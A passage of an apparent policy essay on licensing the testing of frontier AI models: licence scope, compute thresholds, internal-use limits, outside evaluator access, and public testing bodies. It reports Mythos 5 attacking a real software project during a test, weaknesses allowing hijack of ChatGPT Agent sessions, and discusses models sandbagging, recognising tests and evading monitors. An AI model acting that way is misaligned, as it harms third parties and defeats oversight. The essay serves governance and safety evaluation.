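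A model version is one exact set of weights, so a licence for it doesn't cover the model after further training. But the licence doesn't limit which tools the model gets or how many copies run at once. Running 10,000 copies looks more like using a workforce than running a test, such as having one copy work through 40 flaws. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic has had more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time.

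Licensing single experiments gives the regulator the most control, since each application would name the model, the tools, the number of copies and the hours. It would also be very slow. If the model solves 38 of the 40 flaws in the first hour, the laboratory will want to run a harder test that afternoon, but would need another licence first. If the law bans possession, the laboratory would also need separate permission to store the model between experiments.

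A combination would probably work better. The regulator could approve the laboratory's facilities once, then license one set of weights for a class of experiments, with limits on copies, tools and running time. The laboratory would only have to log small changes to the weights. It would need fresh permission if further training raised the model's score on an agreed test by more than a set amount. It would also need permission to add a tool that reaches outside systems or to move a copy off the listed machines.

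### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* divides permission in a different way, by activity:

- A training licence covers developers whose runs exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. They must present detailed plans for reducing risk, including how they would shut a system down.
- A compute licence covers cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. They must track their hardware and check who their customers are.
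- An application licence covers developers who build on a licensed model. Approval is automatic if the application brings no significant increase in capability.

The first two support each other. A data centre exactly at the compute limit would need more than three years for a 10²⁵ run, so a developer could not easily do one in a small unlicensed centre. But forty such centres working together could finish in a month, and none of them would have to check its customers.

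ControlAI's design has no licence for testing, which causes a problem for the hacking test. The training licence would let the laboratory make the model. The laboratory would then produce a version without refusal training, which modifies a licensed model and so would most likely fall under the application licence. Removing refusals stops the model from declining to use its skills but adds no new ones, so the most dangerous version might get automatic approval. The regulator could fix this by making automatic approval depend on safeguards as well as capability.

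ControlAI would also ban some abilities outright, even in models below the computing limits. One ban covers AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems. Read literally, it would outlaw much of what leading laboratories do every day. According to Infobae, Anthropic reported that its Claude models take part in over 90% of its AI research and development.

### Why computing thresholds have weakened

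Regulators can apply computing thresholds before a model exists, but they have become a poorer guide to what the model will be able to do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, covers only models above that figure. A testing licence with the same threshold would exclude most of the Claude models released that year.

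Better algorithms are the main reason. If a new method makes each operation three times as useful, a run of 4 × 10²⁵ operations does the work that once took 1.2 × 10²⁶. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, though McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals.

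In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories could adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that this measure misses the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving tasks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

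The published numbers support Kaplan. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one figure. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower, and therefore better, loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 against o3's 149, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

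Kaplan would rather rely on tests of the finished model, combined with outside auditors and other checks. This is awkward for a testing licence, because a laboratory needs the licence before it can run the tests. A regulator could use a low computing threshold, such as 10²⁵ operations, to decide who has to apply, then use the results of the first licensed tests to decide how strict the remaining terms should be. If the new model turned out no stronger than one already on the market, the laboratory could move to lighter conditions within a week or so.

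### What a ban on sale leaves out

In most testing regimes, "non-commercial" means that nobody pays, and the share-of-costs test for research reactors is looser still.

A developer loses something by withholding a model from sale. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts Amodei's October statement that Anthropic had probably given up a good part of its lead by holding Mythos back from February to June. But the company could use the model itself during that time. According to Fudan University's summary of an Anthropic document, Claude had written over 80% of the code merged into the company's internal repositories by May 2026, up from single digits before early 2025. Engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024.

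Under a 90-day licence that banned only the sale of the new model, the laboratory could still use the model to write software for its existing products and then sell those products. It could also use the model to work on its successor.

Producing more code doesn't speed up research by the same proportion, a point that Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, has examined. If half of a team's work isn't coding and that half gets no faster, even instant coding can at most double the team's output.

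### METR's estimate of the speed-up

The best outside evidence on how much a developer gains is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is based on about 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data, including training records, the scores of unreleased models, staff surveys and interviews. METR is a non-profit that accepts no payment for its evaluations.

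In the main published calculation, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking the other evidence into account, METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but called that number very uncertain.

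The conclusion calls for caution because the index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

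Still, the central figures allow a rough estimate. If Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one and AI accounts for 80% of the extra year, 90 days of AI help are worth about ten weeks of progress at the old pace. That is roughly the most progress a developer could lose from a ban on internal use, because a licence would restrict only the newest model and staff could go on using older ones. The newest model does seem to matter to its users, who reported gains about double those they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

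The models a developer can use in-house may also be well ahead of those it sells. The curves that Kaplan published include an unreleased model from November that scores far above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model internally for research to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei called the rule an experiment and recommended a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists such speed limits among five principles for legislation.

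The rule is the closest thing so far to a non-commercial clause for internal use, but a real one would have to be broader. As announced, the rule doesn't stop engineers from using the model to write product code on the first day.

Two weeks may also be too short to change much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate the effect if a developer kept the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. The median estimates were a delay of about two weeks in the full automation of that research and about four weeks in the automation of nearly all white-collar work. With waits of 60 to 90 days, the median delays were about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. The distributions are very wide, but the median delays were roughly as long as the wait or somewhat longer.

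The length of the wait also matters because Anthropic has recently finished a new model every month or two. With a 14-day wait, it can still use each model for research during much of the time before the next one arrives. A 90-day wait would be a much bigger sacrifice, because Anthropic would usually be doing research with a model one or two generations behind its best.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic checks the 14 days or logs which jobs touched the model, and that the company decides what counts as safety work. This is a fair criticism of a voluntary rule and a good argument for putting the rule in a licence. Outsiders can also read the same data differently from the company. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thought it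 plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Partners, previews, investors, data and papers

Whatever the main clause, developers will want exceptions, and a regulator should settle the common ones in advance.

Free access for selected partners is the most useful kind of access. In Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic let partners use Mythos Preview to repair their own software. Even if nobody pays, the developer gets feedback, goodwill and possibly future customers, while the partners get security work that their competitors can't buy. A workable ban on commercial use should still allow this, because the public benefits from the repairs and the regulator learns how the model behaves outside the laboratory. The licence should name the partners, limit them to listed tasks on their own systems, and forbid the developer to tie access to another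 contract. It should also require partners to use the model through the developer's interface. This is called structured access, and Shevlane explains in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that its main advantage is that the developer can watch how people use the model and cut off their access. These controls can fail. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

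Test licences should bar paid previews. A developer can call almost any early sale a preview, even without limits like those on GPT-5.6's preview, and the regulator will find it hard to end a test once customers depend on the model. A narrow exception that lets developers recover costs, like the one in the drug rules, might help outside researchers whose experiments use a lot of computing power. It would have to cover only the cost of running the model, because developers who could also count training could justify nearly any price.

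Demonstrations for investors are harder to deal with. A listed company may have to tell shareholders about a model that affects its business, and a licence can't forbid disclosures that securities law requires. Anthropic disclosed in its October filing that it had delayed training a new base model, weeks before Amodei's essay presented the delay as a safety measure. The clause should therefore let a developer report results from licensed experiments to investors but forbid it to run the model for them, since a live demonstration is an unapproved use. It should also bar the developer from describing the licence as a government endorsement. No clause can prevent the developer from raising money on the strength of a test score, and it could still raise billions that way.

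The data from a test may be more valuable than the test itself. If the model breaks into 25 of the 40 programs, the laboratory has 25 worked examples of successful attacks that it could use to train a stronger successor. The clause should let the laboratory keep this data, which investigators may need, and use it for safeguards such as filters that recognise attacks. It should forbid the laboratory from training a more capable model on the data. This ban is hard to enforce unless the laboratory records what data goes into each training run.

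Publishing should generally be allowed, because other scientists need to check the results, even though a high score is good advertising. The regulator should be able to block publication of working attacks on unrepaired software and methods that would speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish explained Anthropic's redactions by saying a full account risked giving others a roadmap. But Anthropic decided what to cut from a report about itself. Under a licence the regulator should decide, and it could copy one of METR's terms, which let METR disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

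### Three possible clauses

The first option is a ban on sale: "The holder may not accept payment or anything else of value for access to the model." This is easy to enforce, since auditors can read contracts and bank records, and it would barely hinder safety research. But it is weak because it doesn't restrict internal use. Extending the ban to anything the model produces would close part of that gap, but it would be nearly impossible to enforce in a company where AI writes most of the code, because nobody could tell which parts of a finished product came from the licensed model.

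A ban on external access would go further: "Only listed employees of the holder may send instructions to the model or receive its answers." Officials could check this against account records, though they would need rules for contractors and for cloud companies that store the weights. But it would also end partner programmes like Glasswing and shut out independent evaluators such as METR, unless the licence listed them. The developer could still use the model to build its successor, which is probably the most valuable use and one of the more dangerous. I would not recommend this ban on its own.

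The third clause is the strictest: "The holder may run the model only for the listed experiments, and may not use the results for any other purpose." It is the only one of the three that covers internal use. It is also the hardest to enforce, because an inspector who visits the laboratory can't tell from watching engineers work which model is being used for which task.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job on its chips. Their sample log has columns for the type of work, the user, the model and the data. An auditor could search such a log for every job that used the licensed weights. The SAFE AI draft proposes placing government evaluators inside the company, and they could run this search weekly.

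Dean and Larsen designed the method to measure how much of a company's computing power goes to making models more capable. They think the basic version is too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditors. Auditors checking a testing licence have a simpler task, because they only need to know whether an unlisted job used one particular model, but they have less room for error. In a company with 100,000 chips, 6% is 6,000 chips, which is plenty for a secret research project. The laboratory could reduce the problem by keeping the weights on separate machines that run only licensed jobs.

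| Clause | Enforceability | What the developer can still gain | Cost to safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | High, from contracts and accounts | Product code, research on the next model, free partner trials | Very low |
| No external access | Fairly high, from account records | Product code and research on the next model | High, unless the licence lists outside evaluators |
| Listed experiments only | Low without complete logs or separate machines | Test results and publicity | High, unless the list includes safety work and everyday trials |

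### Safety work and everyday use

Safety researchers could object that the strictest clause would severely limit their work, because listed experiments find the problems that somebody thought to look for. A laboratory that could run only its 40 hacking tests would have had little chance of seeing the behaviour that appeared in everyday use of Mythos Preview.

Safety teams also need strong models as tools. According to IT之家, Kaplan thinks making monitoring models stronger as the models they watch grow larger can help catch escapes and tampering with tests. If the licence barred using the newest model as a monitor, an older and weaker model would have to watch it.

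This objection holds for the bare clause, but it doesn't justify dropping limits on internal use. A regulator could add safety work to the list, as Anthropic did when it exempted such work from its 14-day wait. Safety work may need only a modest amount of computing. Infobae reports that Anthropic used 6% of its research and development compute for safety in one week in July. A regulator could therefore cap the exemption at some multiple of the share a developer usually uses for safety, and still restrict most other internal use.

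Safety work can be hard to separate from commercial work. Training a model to stop cheating on programming tasks is safety work, but it also makes the model a better programmer that customers will pay more for. A reviewer could ask whether the team would still do the work if the model were never going on sale. That question would settle many cases, but not all, and the regulator could ask licence holders to report the doubtful ones.

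Everyday use, such as the logged trial by 50 engineers, needs its own entry on the list. Making the engineers throw away what they produce would spoil the trial, because people don't work normally on something they are about to delete. They could keep ordinary product code, but the licence would bar them from working on the systems that train new models.

A cap on the number of engineers in the trial limits the commercial gain, but the better the model, the larger the gain can still be. If the company has 2,000 engineers and the 50 in the trial each do twice as much work, its total output rises by 2.5%. If the staff polls at Anthropic were right and each did 12 times as much, output would rise by 27.5%, which would be a serious business advantage. The regulator should therefore set the number low at first and look at the logs before allowing more.

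## Licences for outside researchers and public laboratories

If only a developer's own staff are licensed to test a model, everyone else has to rely on the developer's account of the results. Outside researchers and government laboratories could check that account, but in most places they can examine an unreleased model only if the developer lets them. A useful licence for outsiders therefore has to cover access from the developer as well as permission from the state.

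Suppose the laboratory reports that its new model broke into 25 of the 40 repaired programs, and a university team wants to check the result. What the team can learn depends on how much of the model it can access.

### What each level of access can show

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, reviewed the kinds of access that earlier research had used and interviewed AI researchers about what they needed. They found that poor access often limits research, but that needs vary greatly between fields. They proposed a "research API", an interface for outside research and evaluation on proprietary models.

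Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) have since sorted access into three levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, testers send instructions to the model and read its answers. Grey-box access also lets them see part of what happens inside the model and fine-tune it by training it further on their own examples. White-box access gives them full access to the model's internal workings and lets them choose which behaviour to reward in further training. The table applies these levels to the hacking test, with two rows for black-box access and a last row for a team that holds the weights.

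| What the team can do | What it can find out | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Query the version that customers use | Whether that version helps with the attacks | Whether a failure is a refusal or a lack of skill |
| Query a version without refusal training and read its reasoning | How many of the 40 flaws it exploits with the team's instructions | Whether better instructions or more training would raise the score |
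| Fine-tune the model and see the probabilities of its answers | How far extra training raises the score, and how likely rare answers are | Why the model behaved as it did |
| Examine all its internal activity | Whether it seems to have recognised the test or held back | Whether the team has read the internal signs correctly |
| Hold the weights | All of the above, on a copy that doesn't change | How the developer trained and safeguarded the model |

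In the first row, the model might break into 10 programs and refuse to try the other 30. The team couldn't tell whether the developer had exaggerated the model's skill or whether the model had refused 15 programs it could have broken into. Testing a version without refusal training removes most of that doubt, and the model's written reasoning can help the team tell whether it held back or tried and failed.

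Some behaviour is too rare to find by prompting the model. If the model has a one-in-1,000 chance of writing a particular dangerous command on each attempt, the team needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the interface shows the model's probabilities, the team can read the one-in-1,000 figure directly.

Fine-tuning gives a better idea of the upper limit of a model's abilities, because extra training can bring out skills that the model doesn't normally show. Charnock and colleagues consider this especially valuable for models that other people will be able to modify. Researchers have also found patterns linked to honesty and lying in internal activations, the numbers that pass through a model while it works. These patterns might reveal that a model was deliberately doing badly.

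The team can do all of this without holding the weights. The developer can run the model on its own servers and offer even white-box tools through an interface, or invite the team to its offices. A licence should normally allow only these kinds of access, because the weights of LLaMA spread quickly after Meta shared them with approved researchers.

Deeper access is still risky. Testers can use the probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design, and leaked notes on how to get round its safeguards would help an attacker. Testers who work for several developers might also carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically and logs of everything a tester does.

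Testers also need information and time. Even a yes-or-no statement from the developer can help, as when OpenAI confirmed to METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. But the full internal test reports would show whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or repeat tests that went wrong.

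The developer may change the model during those 20 days, so the results might not apply to the version it releases. A licence could require the developer to keep the tested version unchanged until the team has finished, and to list any changes it makes afterwards.

The EU code also requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't explain what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three packages: black-box access with little information for minor updates, grey-box access for models with significantly greater abilities, and white-box access for sudden leaps in ability or for cases where the decision to release depends on the evaluation. A licensing office could use the same packages, but it would often have to choose one before anyone knew how capable the model was. It could start with grey-box access and move to white-box access if the early results were surprising.

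### Permission from the state and from the developer

If the law forbade anyone to run the model without approval, the university team would need a licence from the regulator. It would also need the developer to give it access to the model, because the licence would only make the testing legal.

The developer's permission alone wouldn't be enough either, because under such a ban both the team and the developer would be breaking the law. Even without a ban, the developer might hesitate where sharing a model with a third party counts as deployment, as it may in California and New York.

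Researchers can test a model without its developer's permission if anyone can download its weights. In 2025 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way, on its own servers. Researchers would need permission only from the state to test such models, so a law against possessing them would immediately stop independent research on them unless it also provided for licences.

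The developer has the stronger position when a model is closed. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* mentions experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. A developer can favour friendly reviewers by not answering critics' emails, without ever refusing them. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay on an online forum, warns that the gap between what insiders and outsiders can use may grow. This gap matters more when a company keeps its best models in-house for months.

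Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which deals with a similar problem, researchers who want data from a very large online platform apply to a national regulator. The regulator checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and will publish their results free of charge. It then sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes if access would create serious security weaknesses or endanger trade secrets, and it must suggest another way of meeting the request.

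An AI law could do the same. The regulator would license the university team for the hacking test and require the developer to provide the version of the model without refusal training for 20 working days. If the developer thought this unsafe, it would have to offer an alternative, such as testing in its own building. Developers would have to spend staff time on each team, and few people can supervise such access safely. The duty should therefore apply only to the largest developers, and the regulator should limit how many teams each one has to host at once.

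Security objections will come up in nearly every case, and some will be justified. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluations. It also recommends a shared set of access tiers, which would at least give developers and testers common terms for discussing access.

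Outside evaluators attract attackers. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that thieves had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and run up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to get internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. It already limited knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who discuss them by codename (METR, *How we protect confidential information*, 2026). A university team would probably have weaker protection, so the regulator should inspect its security before granting a licence.

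### Protection for good-faith testing

Much outside testing is of models already on sale, and researchers who test these are more likely to have their accounts closed than to be banned from testing. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) notes that developers may suspend researchers' accounts when enforcing their terms of service, and that few have an adequate appeals process. Some developers offer a safe harbour, a promise not to act against people who report security flaws properly. Mozilla warned that these promises may still leave enough legal risk to discourage research.

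In 2024 a group led by MIT researcher Shayne Longpre asked AI companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers, or close their accounts, for good-faith research that followed the rules for reporting flaws. The group wanted independent bodies to help decide who qualified for these protections, so that companies couldn't protect only the researchers they liked.

A company can withdraw a promise not to sue researchers, though, and it can't stop prosecutors from bringing charges. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy covers people looking for security flaws. It's less clear whether the policy covers someone who tries to make a chatbot explain how to poison a water supply, because the answer may be dangerous without being a flaw in a computer's security. The policy also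 doesn't stop a company from suing.

A testing licence could give firmer protection, because it would list in advance exactly what the researcher may do. The law could bar prosecution, lawsuits and account closures for anything on the list. In exchange, the researcher would report serious flaws privately before making them public and avoid other people's data. The protection should end if the test harms someone outside it.

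Most researchers who find problems in public chatbots will never hold a licence, and they shouldn't need one. Suppose a student notices that a popular model seems to give working instructions for a nerve agent. If the student must apply for a licence before checking whether the problem is real, they will probably give up. A general safe harbour in statute would serve such cases better, with licences reserved for unreleased models and unusually dangerous tests.

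### What METR could conclude from the risk report

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) with much more information than a researcher with an ordinary account has. In October they assessed Anthropic's claim that in July the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend.

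Anthropic had published a redacted version of its case as the *Risk Report* (2026). The case makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version but ran no tests of their own.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

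That last finding shows what a reviewer with confidential access can add, since someone who had read only the public version would have overestimated the monitoring. METR had also received both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A licence could require developers to show reviewers both versions, which would take little effort.

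The reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from its evidence, but not whether the evidence was complete. A bad test result that Anthropic's staff had overlooked, or a test they had never run, wouldn't have appeared in the internal report. The reviewers' agreement also depended on what the July models couldn't do, so it provides little evidence about the models that Anthropic trained in the autumn.

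Readers of the review are even worse off, since they can't see the withheld examples and have to rely on METR's account of what they imply. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication. It redacted nothing, and METR changed only minor wording and some details of its methods. But the public might not hear of a vetoed review, so the published reviews can't show how often companies use that power.

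More access can come with tighter limits on publication. For its November assessment, METR could measure Anthropic's progress itself from internal data, but it had to accept heavy redactions. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, by Chan and Huamani, reports that the redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates, and that METR's own team partly disagreed. In October the reviewers saw less but could publish everything they wrote. A regulator with the legal right to see the redacted material could at least check whether it supported METR's conclusion.

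### What government testers can demand now

The British and American governments already have bodies that test frontier models, and both depend largely on voluntary agreements. Ministers set up what is now the UK AI Security Institute in 2023 as a research organisation inside the government, not as a regulator. Its American counterpart signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that might threaten national security.

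The agreements can produce useful work. In 2025, according to OpenAI, CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them with a known method of taking over AI agents could have seized control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one working day.

The British institute also gets versions that ordinary customers can't use. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) describes a July cybersecurity evaluation in which Mythos 5 ran without the safeguards Anthropic uses on its general-release models. The model attacked a real software project during the test, so public laboratories need strict containment as much as companies do.

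Under voluntary agreements, neither body can insist on a deadline, a particular version of the model or a look at the training data. If a developer offers four days with a finished model a week before launch, the testers must accept those terms or go without access. They also can't make a company cooperate if it has never signed an agreement. The administration can press companies in other ways, such as the export controls it imposed on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, and this may make American companies more willing to help CAISI. But companies that cooperate because they fear the White House may stop when the president changes.

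EU law goes further. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do it, and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can use this power when the documents it has requested aren't enough or when it is investigating systemic risks. But the Act excludes models still in development, so the power is weakest at the stage where a testing licence would apply.

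### An Energy Department programme with access to weights

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would end American testers' dependence on developers' goodwill. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, weights and design details. A developer that refused couldn't deploy the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

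The Department of Energy is a sensible choice because its national laboratories, which design nuclear weapons, have supercomputers, secure buildings and scientists with security clearances. The programme would offer classified testing, with attacks at least as sophisticated as those expected in the real world. Where feasible it would also arrange independent outside assessments, so the bill allows for both public and private testers.

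The bill would require companies to take part in testing, but their models would not have to pass. A company could hand over everything required, learn from the department's report that its model helped testers plan an attack on a power grid, and still legally release it. The bill would leave any power to block a release to be decided later. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing, and update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

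Its definitions also need work. The programme would measure the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include any case where a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Nearly every model on the market would meet that definition, since it covers a chatbot that writes 120 words when asked for 100. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations, however, is too high. Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than that, so the programme would not cover them. The department could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution that became law.

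Moving the weights also creates a security risk, because each extra copy gives thieves another target and the national laboratories would become a very attractive one. The bill allows the department to request weights but doesn't require it to, so the department could often test a model on the developer's machines and request the weights only when it suspected the developer of interfering.

### Isolated government facilities

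Representative Pramila Jayapal published the framework for a National AI Charter Act on October 1, 2026. It isn't yet a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI companies would need a public charter to operate, much as national banks do. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and a new federal authority would handle smaller ones. Companies would have to renew their charters every 10 years.

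High-risk systems would have to demonstrate their safety in isolated government testing facilities and get federal approval before release. This is stricter than the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, because taking part in testing wouldn't be enough. Government officials and certified non-profits could also test systems in use, so some outside researchers would have an official role without needing the developer's invitation.

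Isolation suits the hacking test because a model with no outside connection can't attack anyone's real software. It is poorly suited to other questions, since a model that normally browses the web and sends emails may behave differently when isolated with a fake web, particularly if it recognises the fake. The facilities would need convincing copies of outside services, and for some behaviour the government would still need the supervised everyday trials that only the developer can run.

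Under the framework, charter fees would fund the authority that manages the testing. This would protect the authority from budget cuts but make it depend on the industry it oversees. If a handful of companies paid most of the fees, refusing one of them a charter would lower the authority's income. Charging a fixed fee whether or not a charter is granted would reduce this problem.

### An international or allied laboratory

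A national laboratory can't easily reassure other countries, which may suspect it of hiding bad results about its country's companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would grow out of the existing network of national institutes, starting with evaluations and later adding data-centre audits and inspections. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, to give countries without frontier companies a reason to join.

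The same paper proposes a public-private partnership, led by the United States with its allies, to train frontier models at heavily protected sites. It would start with a pilot project, grow if the pilot went well and eventually absorb other projects. This would help testing because outsiders from several governments could study a model from its first day. But an organisation that both builds and tests a model has a conflict of interest, whether it is public or private, so the partnership would need a separate testing laboratory whose managers answered to someone else.

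The international agency's members would include rivals, and few governments would let a rival's scientists measure exactly how well their own best model breaks into computers. The agency would probably have to run agreed tests and report only whether a model passed, or leave the most sensitive tests to national laboratories and check their procedures. Either approach would give it less information than METR had at Anthropic.

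An international laboratory that only tested models would spend fairly little on computing. The 40 attacks, at two hours each, take 80 hours of model time, a tiny amount compared with a training run that may occupy thousands of chips for months. The main expenses would be secure buildings and people who can design good tests.

### Public or private testers

Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, and *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) specifies that they shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. METR goes further and has accepted no money from AI companies. It also takes no donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models.

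Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. In the older post *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight.

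Gyges is right that outside evaluators lack authority, and a licence could provide it. If the law gave licensed evaluators a right of entry, a company couldn't withdraw their access after a bad report. Social ties between evaluators and company staff would be harder to remove, because the few people who know how to evaluate frontier models have often worked or studied together. Public laboratories would recruit from the same group. They would also answer to politicians, some of whom want particular companies to succeed.

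Six METR employees have access to Anthropic's internal systems. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, and contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. A government could afford such teams more easily than a charity could, but would find it harder to hire them because AI companies pay far more than public salary scales allow.

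Public laboratories have an advantage when testing requires security clearance. To judge whether a model's advice on a biological weapon would work, a tester may need secret government information that private evaluators can't easily get. Clearance adds little for questions about AI research or deception, where private groups and the companies themselves have much of the relevant knowledge.

The government has its own interest in what the tests find, because a model that can break into foreign computers is both a danger to the public and a useful tool for an intelligence agency. If a public laboratory finds that the model can exploit an unknown flaw in software that a hostile government uses, the safe course is to tell the software's maker, but intelligence agencies may want to keep the flaw open. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would give developers another reason for suspicion, since it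 would require the testing programme to develop policy options that include "potential nationalization". A company might be less candid with testers whose report could help the state take it over.

A public laboratory should have a duty to report serious flaws to whoever can repair them, with narrow exceptions approved by someone outside the intelligence services. It should have no say in who owns the company.

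Neither public laboratories nor private evaluators are good enough to do all the testing alone. Public laboratories should lead on weapons and on attacks against critical infrastructure, where secrecy and clearance matter most, while private evaluators could concentrate on deception and automated research. Both should run a few of the same tests. If one team got a model to complete 25 of 40 attacks and another only 12, the regulator would learn that the second team's methods were missing a lot. The teams would need to be independent of each other in practice. At present they aren't entirely, because the UK institute helps to fund METR, which also has a contract with the European AI Office.

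### Who may publish the results

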